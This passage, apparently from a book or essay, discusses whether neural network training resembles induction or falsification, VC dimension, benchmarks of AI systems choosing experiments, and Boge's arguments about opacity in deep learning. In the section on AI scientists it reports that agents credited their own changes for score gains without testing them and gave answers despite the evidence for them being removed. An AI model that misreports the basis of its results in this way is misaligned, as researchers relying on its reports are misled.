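Suppose the training text contains the German and French versions equally often. A model that ignores the name of the language has to make the same prediction for both, so it does best by giving "Hund" and "chien" a probability of one half each, for an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that responds to the name of the language can bring the loss close to zero, so gradient descent moves the weights toward that dependence. It moves them away from dependence on whether the sentence says "word" or "token", because a model that changed its answer would get one of the two sentences wrong.

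Changing "dog" to "cat" also changes the answer, so "Hund" depends on "dog" and "German" together. Let x₁ be 1 if "dog" is present and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be the same for "German". A single neuron can then represent this dependence by computing max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise. The weights in real networks are rarely such round numbers, and Pietsch regards the networks as generalizing this yes-or-no logic to probabilities. If a certain word follows in 70% of otherwise equivalent cases, the loss is lowest when the model gives it a probability of 70%. A word is then relevant if it shifts these probabilities.

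Pietsch claims that, given enough variation in the text, a model that has the difference makers right will have a lower loss than one that has them wrong, so an algorithm that lowers the loss should find at least some of them. He doesn't claim that gradient descent compares pairs of sentences the way Mill would have.

He also points to how engineers prepare the data. They look for text from as many kinds of sources as possible, and they usually delete repeated sentences, which speeds up training and improves the model. This would be odd if repetition mattered most. The practice fits variational induction well but is only weak evidence for it, since almost any statistical method learns more from a new example than from a copy of an old one.

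### From words to the world

Pietsch essentially defines a causal relationship as one that people can use to manipulate an outcome. To show that training tends to find such relationships, he imagines that rain always makes the street wet and that, in 95% of cases, raincoats correctly indicate whether the street is wet. A model that predicts the state of the street from rain alone is never wrong. Any reliance on raincoats introduces errors, so training should lead the model to ignore them.

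The argument works because in this example the cause is also the best predictor. If the reports of rain were right only 90% of the time, raincoats would be the better predictor and training would favor them, just as it favored the metal marker over the shadow in the invented hospital example. The argument also doesn't establish the direction of causation. For a model that has to predict the weather, "wet street" makes a difference to "rain", even though wetting the street doesn't cause rain.

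Pietsch accepts that the method needs text varied enough to cover most of the relevant combinations of words. Suppose a model has been trained only on the "dog" sentence and one in which the English token "cat" translates to the French "chat". Three things have changed at once, so the data don't determine which of them mattered. In such cases, Pietsch expects the network's narrow layers to push it toward a simple solution, because they force it to compress information. He thinks people can judge whether the text was varied enough only afterward, from the quality of the predictions. He attributes invented answers to a lack of data on the topic.

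The homogeneity condition must also hold, which here means that the preceding words must be enough to determine the probabilities of the next one. Anything else that influences the writer must either be irrelevant to the next word or be reflected in the preceding text. Pietsch finds this plausible because models train on long passages (GPT-3, from 2020, could process 2,048 tokens at a time), but he grants that the condition sometimes fails.

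Finally, the structure of the text has to match the structure of the world. Much of the argument depends on this condition, but Pietsch gives it only a clause, that the training texts be "adequately chosen". A model trained on the old medical literature about hormone therapy, for instance, could have learned exactly when to write that the therapy lowers the risk of heart disease, even though that claim was wrong. The example with the dog also concerns a convention between languages, not a cause. Pietsch sees it as a virtue that variational induction finds necessary connections of either kind, but this means that a model can find what makes a difference in text without finding causes.

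Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, put the general objection in terms of confounding. Students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the best grades, because the most able students finish quickly. More data on times and grades won't reveal that ability explains the pattern. Discovering that requires either an expert's knowledge of which explanations are plausible or a different kind of data, such as the results of an intervention. In Pietsch's terms, the homogeneity condition fails because the students who differ in time also differ in ability.

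Text is unusual passive data, however, because it contains both things Lange and Kording ask for: what experts think and what happened when somebody intervened. A language model can therefore learn about causes secondhand, from reports of drug trials or from a story in which someone hoses down a street under a clear sky. A network trained only on X-rays and diagnoses can't learn this way. Pietsch's account therefore seems most convincing for language models, partly because other people have already done the experiments and written about them.

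### Does training refute hypotheses?

Karl Popper denied that science works by induction. No number of black ravens proves that all ravens are black, but one white raven refutes it, so he thought scientists should propose bold hypotheses and try to refute them. In *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, Buchholz and Raidl (2022; final version 2025) argue that neural networks learn in roughly this way. They use Imre Lakatos's refinement of Popper's view, in which scientists reject a hypothesis only once they have a better one.

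On this reading, every setting of the weights is a hypothesis about how inputs relate to outputs. Let R(h) be the average loss of hypothesis h on the training data. Gradient descent turns the current hypothesis hₖ into a slightly different one, hₖ₊₁, and hₖ counts as refuted if and only if

R(hₖ₊₁) < R(hₖ)

Because R is an average over all the examples, one mislabeled X-ray can't refute anything. Popper required a "reproducible effect" for a refutation but didn't say how large it had to be, and Buchholz and Raidl think this formula makes the idea precise. They find further parallels. The network's architecture (its layers and connections) stays fixed during training, much as an astronomer takes her telescope's optics for granted while she tests a theory about planets. Popper also wanted scientists to replace a refuted hypothesis with the simplest one that fits the evidence. Gradient descent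 similarly tends toward solutions with small weights, which researchers commonly regard as simple, even when the loss function doesn't reward small weights. This tendency is called implicit regularization.

Pietsch replies that gradient descent adjusts a model slightly in response to each piece of data rather than discarding the model. Popper's scientist needs creativity and intuition to make a bold guess, and nothing in the algorithm corresponds to that. She also starts from substantial assumptions about her subject, whereas the choices engineers make before training, such as the number of layers, aren't assumptions about language. An inductive method can favor simple models too, if the preference follows from a mechanical rule.

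Buchholz and Raidl concede part of this in advance. They describe training as automated and rule-based, and admit that it's unclear what would make a setting of the weights bold. Their criterion for refutation also fits practice only loosely. Training usually estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples and updates the weights without checking the loss on the whole dataset, so a worse hypothesis can replace a better one.

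Pietsch seems right about a single training step. If the weight on the metal marker goes from 0.500 to 0.501, nearly every prediction stays the same, and it would be strange to say that the network has given up a theory. But thousands of such steps can add up to an entirely different rule, so whether training adjusts a model or replaces it depends partly on how far apart in training the two compared versions are. Describing training either way does not make the resulting model causal. On Buchholz and Raidl's account, a hypothesis needs only a low average error on the training data to survive, and the rule that relies on the marker has that.

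### Falsifiability and the VC dimension

An earlier comparison with Popper was about whole families of rules. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced a measure of how flexible such a family is, now called the VC dimension. *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* (Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik, 2009) compares it with a measure of falsifiability that Popper proposed in the 1930s.

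A family of rules, each of which labels points plus or minus, shatters a set of points if, for every possible labeling of the set, some rule in the family gets all the labels right. The family's VC dimension is the size of the largest set it can shatter, or infinite if there is no largest set.

The VC dimension of straight lines in the plane is three. Three points that don't lie on one line have eight possible labelings. In two of these, all the labels are the same, and a line that passes to one side of the points fits them. In the other six, one point's label differs from the other two, and a line can separate that point from the others.

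Any four points can be labelled plus and minus in a way that no line can separate. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on its edge, no line can separate that point from the other three, because a line with all three corners on one side has the whole triangle on that side. Otherwise the four points are the corners of a four-sided figure whose diagonals cross. No line can separate the ends of one diagonal from the ends of the other, because the diagonals would then lie entirely on opposite sides of the line, but they share a point.

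So a claim that some line separates two groups can't fail on three points in a triangle, whatever their labels, but it can fail on any four. Because a good fit to many points would be unlikely if no line worked well in general, it justifies some confidence about new cases. A standard form of the guarantee, for a family with VC dimension h and m training examples, holds with probability at least 1 − η:

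error on new data ≤ training error + √( [h(ln(2m/h) + 1) + ln(4/η)] / m )

Corfield and colleagues use the example of telling women from men by weight, height and waist size. The rules are now flat planes in three dimensions, which have a VC dimension of four. With 10,000 people in the sample and η = 0.05, the square root is about 0.065, so a plane that misclassifies 10% of the sample will misclassify at most about 16.5% of new people. With 1,000 people, the margin grows from 6.5 to 18 percentage points. If h is as large as m, the margin is more than 100 points and the bound guarantees nothing. The guarantee also assumes that the new people come from the same distribution as the sample, so it would not have held for the network that moved to another hospital.

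Popper's measure is similar to the VC dimension but uses a different arrangement of points. He defined the dimension of a theory as the number d such that no d observations can refute it but some d + 1 observations can. For lines in the plane this gives two, because three points in a row labelled plus, minus, plus refute the claim that a line separates the pluses from the minuses. The VC dimension depends on the arrangement of points that is easiest for the family to separate, while Popper's depends on the hardest. The VC dimension of flat boundaries therefore rises with the dimension of the space, while Popper's stays at two.

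Popper also tied falsifiability to the number of free parameters, but this doesn't work in general. The rules "plus where sin(bx) is positive, minus where it is negative" use sine curves, which Popper called simple, and have a single parameter, b. Yet they can shatter sets of points of any size, because b can be as large as needed, so their VC dimension is infinite.

Corfield and colleagues consider that Popper may simply have made a mistake, but they also offer a kinder reading, that he was interested in a different activity. Suppose a researcher has measured a woman of 60 kg and 160 cm with an 80 cm waist, and a man of 70 kg and 170 cm with a 90 cm waist. A woman of 80 kg and 180 cm with a 100 cm waist would refute the claim that a plane separates the sexes, because the three sets of measurements lie on a straight line with the man's in the middle. Popper's scientist deliberately looks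 for such a woman. The VC guarantee is for someone who takes the data as they come and wants to know how often the rule will be wrong. Seldin and Schölkopf, in *On the Relations and Differences between Popper Dimension, Exclusion Dimension and VC-Dimension*, also suggest that the two measures differ because falsification is active and supervised learning is passive.

Large neural networks can fit almost any labels, so their VC dimension suggests that they should overfit badly, but in practice they often predict new cases well. Buchholz and Raidl therefore based their own comparison on implicit regularization instead of the VC dimension. Implicit regularization concerns the particular rule that training arrives at, not the whole family of rules the network could learn.

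### What fitting a fixed dataset leaves out

A person in the room with the light switches can choose which one to flip, while gradient descent gets only a list of old switch positions and lamp states. If two switches always moved together in the past, training on the list can't show which one works the lamp, but the person can find out by flipping one of them. Pietsch describes the logic of language models as "essentially a variant of the experimental method", but training doesn't include choosing what to vary. It can use only the differences already in the data. Buchholz and Raidl list the fixed dataset among the differences between training and science, and recommend that engineers keep confronting their networks with new and problematic data.

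A network in training also doesn't choose its question. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, points out that a predictive model generally gets its problem, the form of its inputs and outputs, its data and its measure of success from people. If the only labels are "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", training can't lead to the proposal that the first label covers two different diseases. Neurons in the hidden layers may well come to stand for something in between, as Pietsch supposes, but the training procedure doesn't put these concepts forward for anyone to examine. (Boge's account of deep learning, which comes next, is partly about who forms the concepts after a discovery.)

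Training also has no way to respond to criticism. If a colleague suspects that a network is recognizing the hospital and not the disease, somebody has to turn the objection into a test. Zech and colleagues did this by building training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between two hospitals. This was a textbook use of the method of difference by the researchers, who compared the trained networks as their cases.

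All this applies to training on a fixed dataset, not to machines in general. Lange and Kording stress that causes are much easier to learn if the learner can intervene. In the earlier example with X and Y, a learner that could set X would only have to try 0 and 1 repeatedly and see whether Y followed.

King describes Adam, a robot from the 2000s that studied the genes of yeast. It represented competing hypotheses in logic, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory equipment and revised the hypotheses' probabilities. Its successor, Eve, screened compounds for possible drugs and used each round of results to choose the next. King reserves the term "AI Scientist" for systems that go through this whole cycle, and doesn't count a predictive model as one just because scientists find its predictions valuable.

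### Systems that choose experiments

By 2026, general-purpose language models could do this kind of work too, at least when the experiments run on a computer. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this most directly in *TasteVal*, which tests how well models choose experiments in AI research. Its eight tasks cover topics such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The tasks are secret, but the paper includes one that wasn't used. In it, the researcher must choose 500 million tokens from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, so that a small language model trained on them predicts held-out text as well as possible.

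Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two models to separate the choice of experiments from programming skill. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a second model, the same in every run, writes and runs the code and reports back. The first model reads the report and designs the next experiment. Each run is limited to 40 hours on one graphics processor and 120 hours of real time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, who worked under the same conditions without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The best expert attempt on each task served as the standard.

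The main result is a ratio of computing time. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model's ratio is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models from 2023 to 2026, with six runs per task. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 each, about a thirtieth of the experts' $9,123. GPT-4, from 2023, had a ratio of 0.03. The ratio for the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. Final scores, regardless of computing time, have risen more steadily, doubling about every 15 months relative to the experts.

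So AI systems can now do more than fit the data they are given, but it is harder to say how closely their work resembles good science. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that the tested models submitted. It found many that combined known techniques and some that modified one, but none with a component that was new to the literature. Of the experts' solutions, 20% were standard recipes, 72% were combinations and 8% were modifications, so none of them had a new component either. Perhaps tasks of this size, with a fixed score to improve, don't require new ideas.

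The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest human runs began by measuring how much the score varied when the same experiment was repeated, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another of the tested models, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. In terms of the method of difference, it often credited its own change for a difference in score without ruling out chance. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey from August 2026, warns of a related failure, in which an agent changes a method, a dataset and a setting all at once and then credits its own idea with the improvement without having tested that idea.

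Outside such tasks, the record is weaker. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that agents based on language models routinely ignored evidence they had gathered, committed to hypotheses without testing them and kept their beliefs when the data contradicted them. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) applies what amounts to the method of difference to the agents themselves. The researchers gave agents biological data to analyze and then changed the data. Harmless changes, such as renaming and shuffling the genes, altered the answers no more often than running the agent again. But when the researchers removed the evidence for the correct answer, agents running on Claude models still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. The agents often noticed that the evidence was missing and gave the old answer anyway.

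Feedback may be one reason for the contrast. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, every submission is scored on validation data, so a bad idea soon gets a bad score. When they hid the scoring rule and the validation data on four of the tasks, the ratio for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the ratio for an older model fell by a similar proportion. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. More structure might also help. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) presents a protocol that requires an agent to record a probability for each hypothesis, tie every change in that probability to a specific piece of evidence, and keep the whole history. Under this protocol, the agent eventually rated some hypotheses improbable that it had first rated likely, and vice versa.

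Jaffe and Sherburn also gave every model its problem, and they say they didn't measure how well models choose problems worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to measuring this, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model it reports agreed with experienced researchers about which proposal was better 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimated agreement among humans was 77%.

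Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue more broadly that AI agents are not built to make discoveries autonomously in the natural sciences. In the successes they review, including a drug candidate for an eye disease and millions of candidate crystals, people had specified the problem, supplied the data and decided what would count as success. They also think models learn too little about failure, because journals seldom publish it. They exempt mathematics, where a proof checker can report an error within seconds, whereas an attempt to synthesize a new material can take months and still need interpretation.

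### Two kinds of learning

None of this evidence, good or bad, is about gradient descent, because Opus 5.5 has finished training before it works on one of Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks. Its weights stay fixed during the task, and what it learns from one experiment to the next is in its notes and the reports it reads. Its results show that training can produce a system that chooses experiments well, but not that training itself works by choosing experiments.

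The published sample task contains both kinds of learning. The small language model fits whatever text it gets. The large model chooses that text, for example by leaving out spam or increasing the share of Zulu, and compares the results. If either model is using Mill's method of difference, it is the large one, and each full training run of the small model gives it a single data point.

Bisht and colleagues recommend training AI systems with scientific simulations that check their work. A model trained this way could choose an experiment, receive the result and have its weights adjusted accordingly. Experiments would then be part of training, so the objection that training uses only a fixed dataset would no longer apply. But people would still build the simulation and decide what to reward.

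## Boge's case that deep learning models carry no scientific content

Whether or not training resembles induction, it produces a function with fixed numerical parameters. In 2022 the philosopher of science Florian Boge argued that these parameters generally don't have to represent anything in the world for the function to predict well, so a deep learning model (a trained network with several hidden layers) explains nothing by itself. He added that scientists often don't know what a network has learned from its data. If he is right about both, networks could produce discoveries that nobody understands.

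Boge accepts that deep learning models can predict well. One of his examples is a network trained on old materials science papers, which picked out compounds likely to turn heat into electricity. Researchers later discovered between 20% and 45% of its top 50 candidates within 3 to 18 years of the last papers in its training data. His concern is with explaining why those compounds work.

### Which model scientists could learn from

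Boge distinguishes three things people can mean when they call a neural network a model. They can mean that the network is a crude model of a brain, that its learning algorithm is an abstract model of how people learn, or that the input–output function produced by training models patterns in whatever data people supply. Boge's argument is about this function, because only it could teach a physicist about particles. The other two could at best teach her about brains and learners.

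Boge compares deep learning models with the damped oscillator equation, whose symbols all get new meanings when it describes a chemical instead of a spring. Much of science works this way. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) calls a model "local" when most of its elements stand for an element of the phenomenon.

Boge's contrasting case is a small network that computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and otherwise 0. These weights do the job:

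h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

If only one input is 1, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so y is 1. If both are 1, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so y is 0. The inputs could stand for the truth of two statements, two switches in a circuit or two events. The meaning of y changes with them, but the −1 and the −2 get no new meaning. A different network, with y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁), gives the same four answers, and someone who only wants the answers has no reason to prefer either network.

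Boge's word for such models is "c-instrumental", where the c stands for content. A model is c-instrumental if most of its elements need no meaning for it to predict well. Some older models also qualify. The Rydberg formula of the 19th century gives the wavelengths λ of the light that hydrogen emits:

1/λ = R(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²)

With n₁ = 2, n₂ = 3 and the measured constant R, the formula gives a wavelength of 656 nanometers, hydrogen's red line. Physicists used the formula for decades without knowing what the whole numbers stood for. Niels Bohr's model of the atom later linked them to electron orbits.

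The definition is about what prediction requires, so it leaves open whether someone could find a meaning in the weights afterward. Finding one is easy in the first exclusive-or network, because h₂ is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Boge accepts that neurons in image networks respond to things like edges and colors. A referee suggested that a network might therefore have developed a model of its own, which could help people understand the data directly. Boge replied that a model is a tool that conscious agents use, and he doubts networks are such agents. Until a scientist builds a model out of what she finds in the network, he considers talk of an internal model a metaphor.

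This reply depends heavily on Boge's definition of a model. Richens and Everitt proved that one can recover a causal model from a robust agent's behavior. Boge could accept that and still deny that the agent had a model before anyone recovered it. But a physicist wants to know whether her network contains anything worth recovering, and she couldn't learn that from his denial.

### False assumptions and missing meanings

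Scientific models are often deliberately inaccurate, which Boge treats as a separate matter. His example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Schelling placed dots of two colors on a grid with some empty squares and let a dot move if too few of its neighbors shared its color. Even mild preferences produced separate neighborhoods, because when one dot leaves, its neighbors of the same color lose a similar neighbor and may move too.

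Schelling's model simplifies a city to a chessboard, and people still disagree about whether it explains actual segregation or only shows how segregation could arise. Either way, it shows that segregation can appear without institutional racism, and later studies found some evidence for a similar mechanism in real cities. The model is informative because its parts have meanings. Each dot represents a household and the rule for moving represents a preference about neighbors, so a reader can follow how those preferences lead to segregation.

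A network trained on housing records might predict moves far better than Schelling's board, but nobody would know which of its weights, if any, corresponded to a preference. Boge relies on the philosopher Henk de Regt's account, in which understanding requires concepts that people can reason with, for example by picturing a mechanism, tracing causes, or judging roughly what would happen without doing the full calculation. On this account, a lack of meaning hinders understanding more directly than a false assumption, which is often harmless.

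### From a network's output to an explanation

Boge thinks scientists can still reach an explanation with a network's help, but they have to decide what the inputs and outputs mean before training. Then they have to work out what the trained function represents, given those meanings, and finally use knowledge from elsewhere to connect that to a mechanism.

Particle physics shows how this works. A detector produces electrical signals, which physicists interpret as energy left behind by passing particles, and from which they reconstruct tracks and momenta. They then simulate collisions with and without a hypothetical particle, label them "signal" and "background", and train a network to tell them apart. If the training set contains equal numbers of both, the best possible output for a collision x is

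s(x) = p(x | signal) / [p(x | signal) + p(x | background)]

An output of 0.8 therefore means that the collision is four times as probable when the particle is produced as when only background processes occur. The output has this meaning only because physicists chose the labels. If real data contain more signal-like collisions than the background can account for, the theory behind the labels offers the explanation that the particle exists.

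One could object that all science works like this, and that no model explains much in isolation. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes a similar argument by Meskhidze, who holds that cosmologists gain understanding from machine learning when they use it alongside their simulations of how matter clusters. Boge's three steps allow for such cases. He and Meskhidze seem to differ mainly over how much of that understanding to credit to the network and how much to the physics around it.

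Boge also compares networks with ordinary computer simulations, which can be just as hard to follow. A climate simulation starts from a concept of its target, with air, oceans and heat, and calculates what data such a world would produce, whereas a network starts from the data and people have to connect it to the target later. Simulations can also include assumptions known to be false. One global climate simulation of the 1950s was unstable, and modelers fixed the problem by assuming that the air's kinetic energy stays constant, although some of it turns into heat. But they knew what they had assumed and could try to replace the assumption when they had better computers. Nobody can do the same with a network weight without knowing what it stands for.

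### Not knowing how and not knowing what

Philosophers call a process opaque to someone who doesn't know everything about it that matters for her purposes. Boge distinguishes two kinds of opacity in deep learning. How-opacity is not knowing how a network changed its function in response to the data, and what-opacity is not knowing what in the data the network learned to use.

*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that how-opacity can't be ignorance of the training procedure, because that is simple enough for students to program. It places the opacity in the trained network. People can't follow the actual course of millions of small adjustments. Boge doubts that this harms understanding much. Somebody can learn from Schelling's model without knowing the programming language, or even whether Schelling used a computer.

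In *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, Boge also argues that this kind of ignorance is not new. He compares networks with measuring instruments, whose makers often have only a rough idea of their detailed behavior. The uncertainty grows when parts from several manufacturers have to work together. Physicists accept this and keep reassessing their instruments. Boge does, however, consider what-opacity special to AI, and his main evidence for it comes from two studies of simulated particle collisions.

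### What networks found in collision data

Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson (2014), in *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning*, trained networks to recognize collisions that produce hypothetical Higgs bosons. The background was pairs of top quarks, which decay into the same kinds of particles. Each simulated collision came with 21 measurements, mostly the momenta of the particles that reach the detector. Physicists usually add quantities that they calculate from these. The most useful is the invariant mass, which for two particles is given by

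m² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |p₁ + p₂|²

where E is energy and p is momentum, in units that make the speed of light 1. If both particles came from the decay of a single heavier one, m is the mass of that heavier particle. Two electrons or positrons of 500 GeV each that fly off in opposite directions give a mass of 1,000 GeV, because their momenta cancel. At right angles to each other, they give about 707 GeV. No single measurement reveals the mass, and neither does any weighted sum of them.

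Baldi and colleagues calculated seven such masses for every collision. They trained a shallow network with one hidden layer and a deep network with five layers, using the 21 measurements, the seven masses or both. The scores below use the same scale as Zech and colleagues' scores for pneumonia, so guessing gives 0.5.

| | 21 measurements | 7 calculated masses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow network | 0.733 | 0.777 | 0.816 |
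| Deep network | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.885 |

Adding the masses to the inputs improved the shallow network a great deal but the deep network hardly at all. Baldi and colleagues concluded that the deep network was learning the physicists' insight by itself. Size doesn't explain the difference, because a shallow network with 10,000 hidden neurons had more parameters than the deep one and still scored only 0.790 on the measurements.

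This result was striking for machine learning in 2014 and is routine today, but it doesn't fully show what the network learned. The deep network did much better with the raw measurements than with the masses alone, so it must have used something besides the masses. It might also have used other combinations of the measurements that serve the same purpose. In a second task, with particles predicted by the theory of supersymmetry, both kinds of network gained little from the physicists' calculated features, and the deep one was only slightly better.

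Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2018), in *What is the Machine Learning?*, found a more direct test. They simulated a new heavy particle that decays into an electron and a positron, against a background in which a photon produces the same pair. The networks received only the energies and momenta of the pair. To find out whether the invariant mass mattered, Chang and colleagues removed the information about it from the data by giving each collision a weight:

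weight = constant / (how common that mass is among collisions of the same kind)

Suppose that 80 of 100 signal collisions have a high mass and 20 a low one, while 10 of 100 background collisions have a high mass and 90 a low one. Before weighting, a high mass is a strong sign of the new particle. After weighting, each high-mass signal collision counts for 1/80 and each low-mass one for 1/20, so the weights in each group add up to 1. High-mass background collisions likewise count for 1/10 each and low-mass ones for 1/90, and the mass no longer helps to tell signal from background. Chang and colleagues call this "planing", after the way carpenters smooth a board.

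In one version of the simulation, the new particle interacted equally with left-handed and right-handed particles (handedness is a property related to their spin). After planing by mass, a deep network scored 0.494, no better than guessing. In the other version, the new particle interacted only with left-handed particles, and the network still scored 0.626 after planing by mass. Chang and colleagues noticed that the electron and the positron tended to leave at different angles to the beam. When they also planed by a measure of that difference, the score fell to 0.532. They couldn't tell whether the small remaining advantage over guessing came from physics or from noise introduced by the weighting.

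Chang and colleagues trained new networks on the weighted data, whereas Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes the network as losing the information after its training. Their result is therefore mainly about the data. Once the mass was uninformative, the networks found no other useful information in the version with equal interactions, so a network that did well on the original data must have used information about the mass. It doesn't follow that any neuron or pattern of neurons represents the mass as a quantity.

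Chang and colleagues make a similar point with a simpler example. They trained a network with ten hidden neurons to separate points inside a circle from points outside it. The boundary it learned was roughly circular, but the network had no way to identify it as a circle.

### Are these two kinds of opacity?

Boge argues that what-opacity is independent of how-opacity. He counts two kinds of opacity as independent if people can reduce them by studying separate sets of variables that refer to different features of the process. The planing study varied physical quantities and ignored the networks' inner workings. For the opposite case, he uses a 2017 study in which Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby tracked how much information each hidden layer carried about the input and about the correct answer. They found that the layers gained information about the answer in the first phase of training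 and lost information about the input in the second. Because the data were arbitrary dots on a sphere, the study revealed something about how networks learn but nothing about any subject matter. Later work found that the result depends on the network's activation functions, but Boge's argument relies only on the difference in method between the two studies.

The examples show that scientists can work on one question and leave the other aside, but Boge's criterion seems too easily met to show more than that. A driver can find her speed from the rotation of the wheels, and a police officer can find it from a radar echo. They use separate variables that refer to different things, but both measure the same speed. Similarly, a complete account of how a network turns inputs into outputs might answer most questions about what it uses. Boge himself says that many methods reduce both kinds of opacity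 at once.

In 2024, the philosopher and computer scientist Anders Søgaard divided opacity differently. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it can't say why it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they can't say how its parameters came from the training data. To test which features of networks cause each kind of opacity, Søgaard proposed adding one such feature to a model that everyone can follow, such as a short decision tree (a list of if-then rules), and seeing whether people can still follow it.

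By this test, size is enough to make a model inference-opaque, since nobody can keep track of a tree with a million rules. Training in small batches whose order affects the result is enough to make a model training-opaque, even if it has only two parameters. Parameters without a defined meaning, which are central to Boge's argument, cause neither kind of opacity. Søgaard points out that scientists already use variables that combine others. A rule about mass is no harder to follow than one about volume and density, although mass is their product. He found no small model that was inference-opaque and suspects that none exists.

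Mass is a convenient example, however, because everyone already has the concept. Suppose a rule instead depended on 0.37 times the volume minus 2.1 times the density. The tree would be just as short, and anyone could say why it gave its answer, but they might not know what that quantity corresponds to in the world. Søgaard is asking how an output follows from an input, while Boge is asking what the inputs have in common that makes the prediction succeed. With a small model, we may be able to answer the first question but not the second. In his later comparison with instruments, Boge says that even in rather small networks it isn't clear at first what the individual units are doing.

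Søgaard argues more convincingly against Boge's claim that what-opacity is unique to deep networks. Other learning methods also produce large models with hidden variables, and people don't always know what these models have learned. Boge has since conceded that his concerns may extend to any system that combines complex learning with a sufficiently general function.

### Discovery without the concepts to explain it

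Chang and colleagues could test for the mass because they knew which quantities to try. They had also simulated the data, so they knew what the right answer should look like. Researchers making a real discovery would have neither advantage. Boge is most worried about networks that learn without labels, which group the data by whatever patterns they find. When the data have labels, somebody has already decided what the categories mean, and this suggests an explanation for the result.

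Physicists have tried this with autoencoders, networks that compress each collision into a few numbers and then reconstruct it from them. A network trained mostly on ordinary collisions reconstructs those well and strange ones badly, so a large error marks a possible anomaly. Farina, Nakai and Shih reported in 2020 that this works even if the training data contain some anomalies, as long as there aren't too many. Physicists could therefore train such a network on real collisions, without a theory of what they are looking for.

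Suppose the network then flags a group of collisions that fits no known theory. Boge calls this the deep learning predicament. In his worst case, scientists exploring without much guidance from theory use a network trained without labels, and its output leads to an unexpected discovery that only radically new concepts can explain. The network may have used exactly the feature that would lead to those concepts, but people can't identify it, because the usual methods of interpretation rely on existing categories.

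Michael Faraday's work on magnetism shows that forming concepts can be slow even without a neural network. He experimented with little theory to guide him and came to describe what he saw in terms of lines of magnetic force. The concept took two decades to develop fully and eventually led to James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Particle physicists have also been surprised by their findings. Isidor Rabi asked "Who ordered that?" after the discovery of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron.

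Both cases also suggest that the problem is partly an old one, since scientists have often found things before they could explain them. But Faraday could see the pattern he had no theory for, whereas physicists using the network may not know which feature made the collisions stand out. They could still examine the flagged collisions by ordinary means, such as by plotting their masses and angles. The difficulty would be serious only if the important feature were a combination of many measurements that nobody thought to plot.

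Boge claims only that the predicament could occur. One of his reasons is also weaker now than in 2022, when he could say that networks were unable to put the concepts behind their discoveries into words. Language models now interpret experiments and suggest new ones, as they did in Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, so scientists could ask one to propose concepts for another network's anomalies. The scientists would still have to check whether the proposals were true.

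### Stand-ins for concepts

By 2024, Boge was giving networks more credit, arguing that they develop "functional concept proxies", parts of a network that function as concepts in some tasks but not in others. For instance, researchers had identified neurons associated with trees in a network that generates pictures. When they set those neurons to zero, the trees disappeared from the pictures.

Another of his examples fits poorly with the contrast he drew in 2022. Raban Iten and colleagues trained a network called SciNet to predict the motion of a damped pendulum, and forced it to pass everything it used through three neurons. One neuron tracked the damping and another the spring constant, while the third stayed almost unused. So two of the neurons matched symbols in the oscillator equation, although nobody had assigned them those meanings.

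The two positions are compatible, strictly speaking. Boge said in 2022 that a network can predict without its parts having any meaning, and SciNet doesn't refute that. But he had also suggested that it was unclear whether the parameters represent anything, which is harder to maintain for a network like SciNet. He now also accepts that the function as a whole may represent its target in a limited sense.

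Boge doesn't call these structures concepts, because concepts are connected to other concepts. The picture generator also had neurons that produced meaningless gray-violet smudges, and he takes this to mean that it had learned which pixels occur together but had no concept of a bed or a tree. He supposes that the physics networks similarly lacked any link between mass and the concept of a particle. That seems likely for a network that only sorts collisions into two classes, but he supports it by imagining that the network would fail at other tasks, without testing whether it would.

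The change sharpens Boge's worry about discovery. Researchers often compare networks that use shortcuts to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unconscious cues. Boge describes the opposite case, the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", in which a network relies on a feature that holds in new data but for which people have no concept. On the newer view, scientists may have a model that contains what they are looking for and be unable to recognize it, which could not happen if the network's parts had no content.

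### AlphaFold and the folding problem

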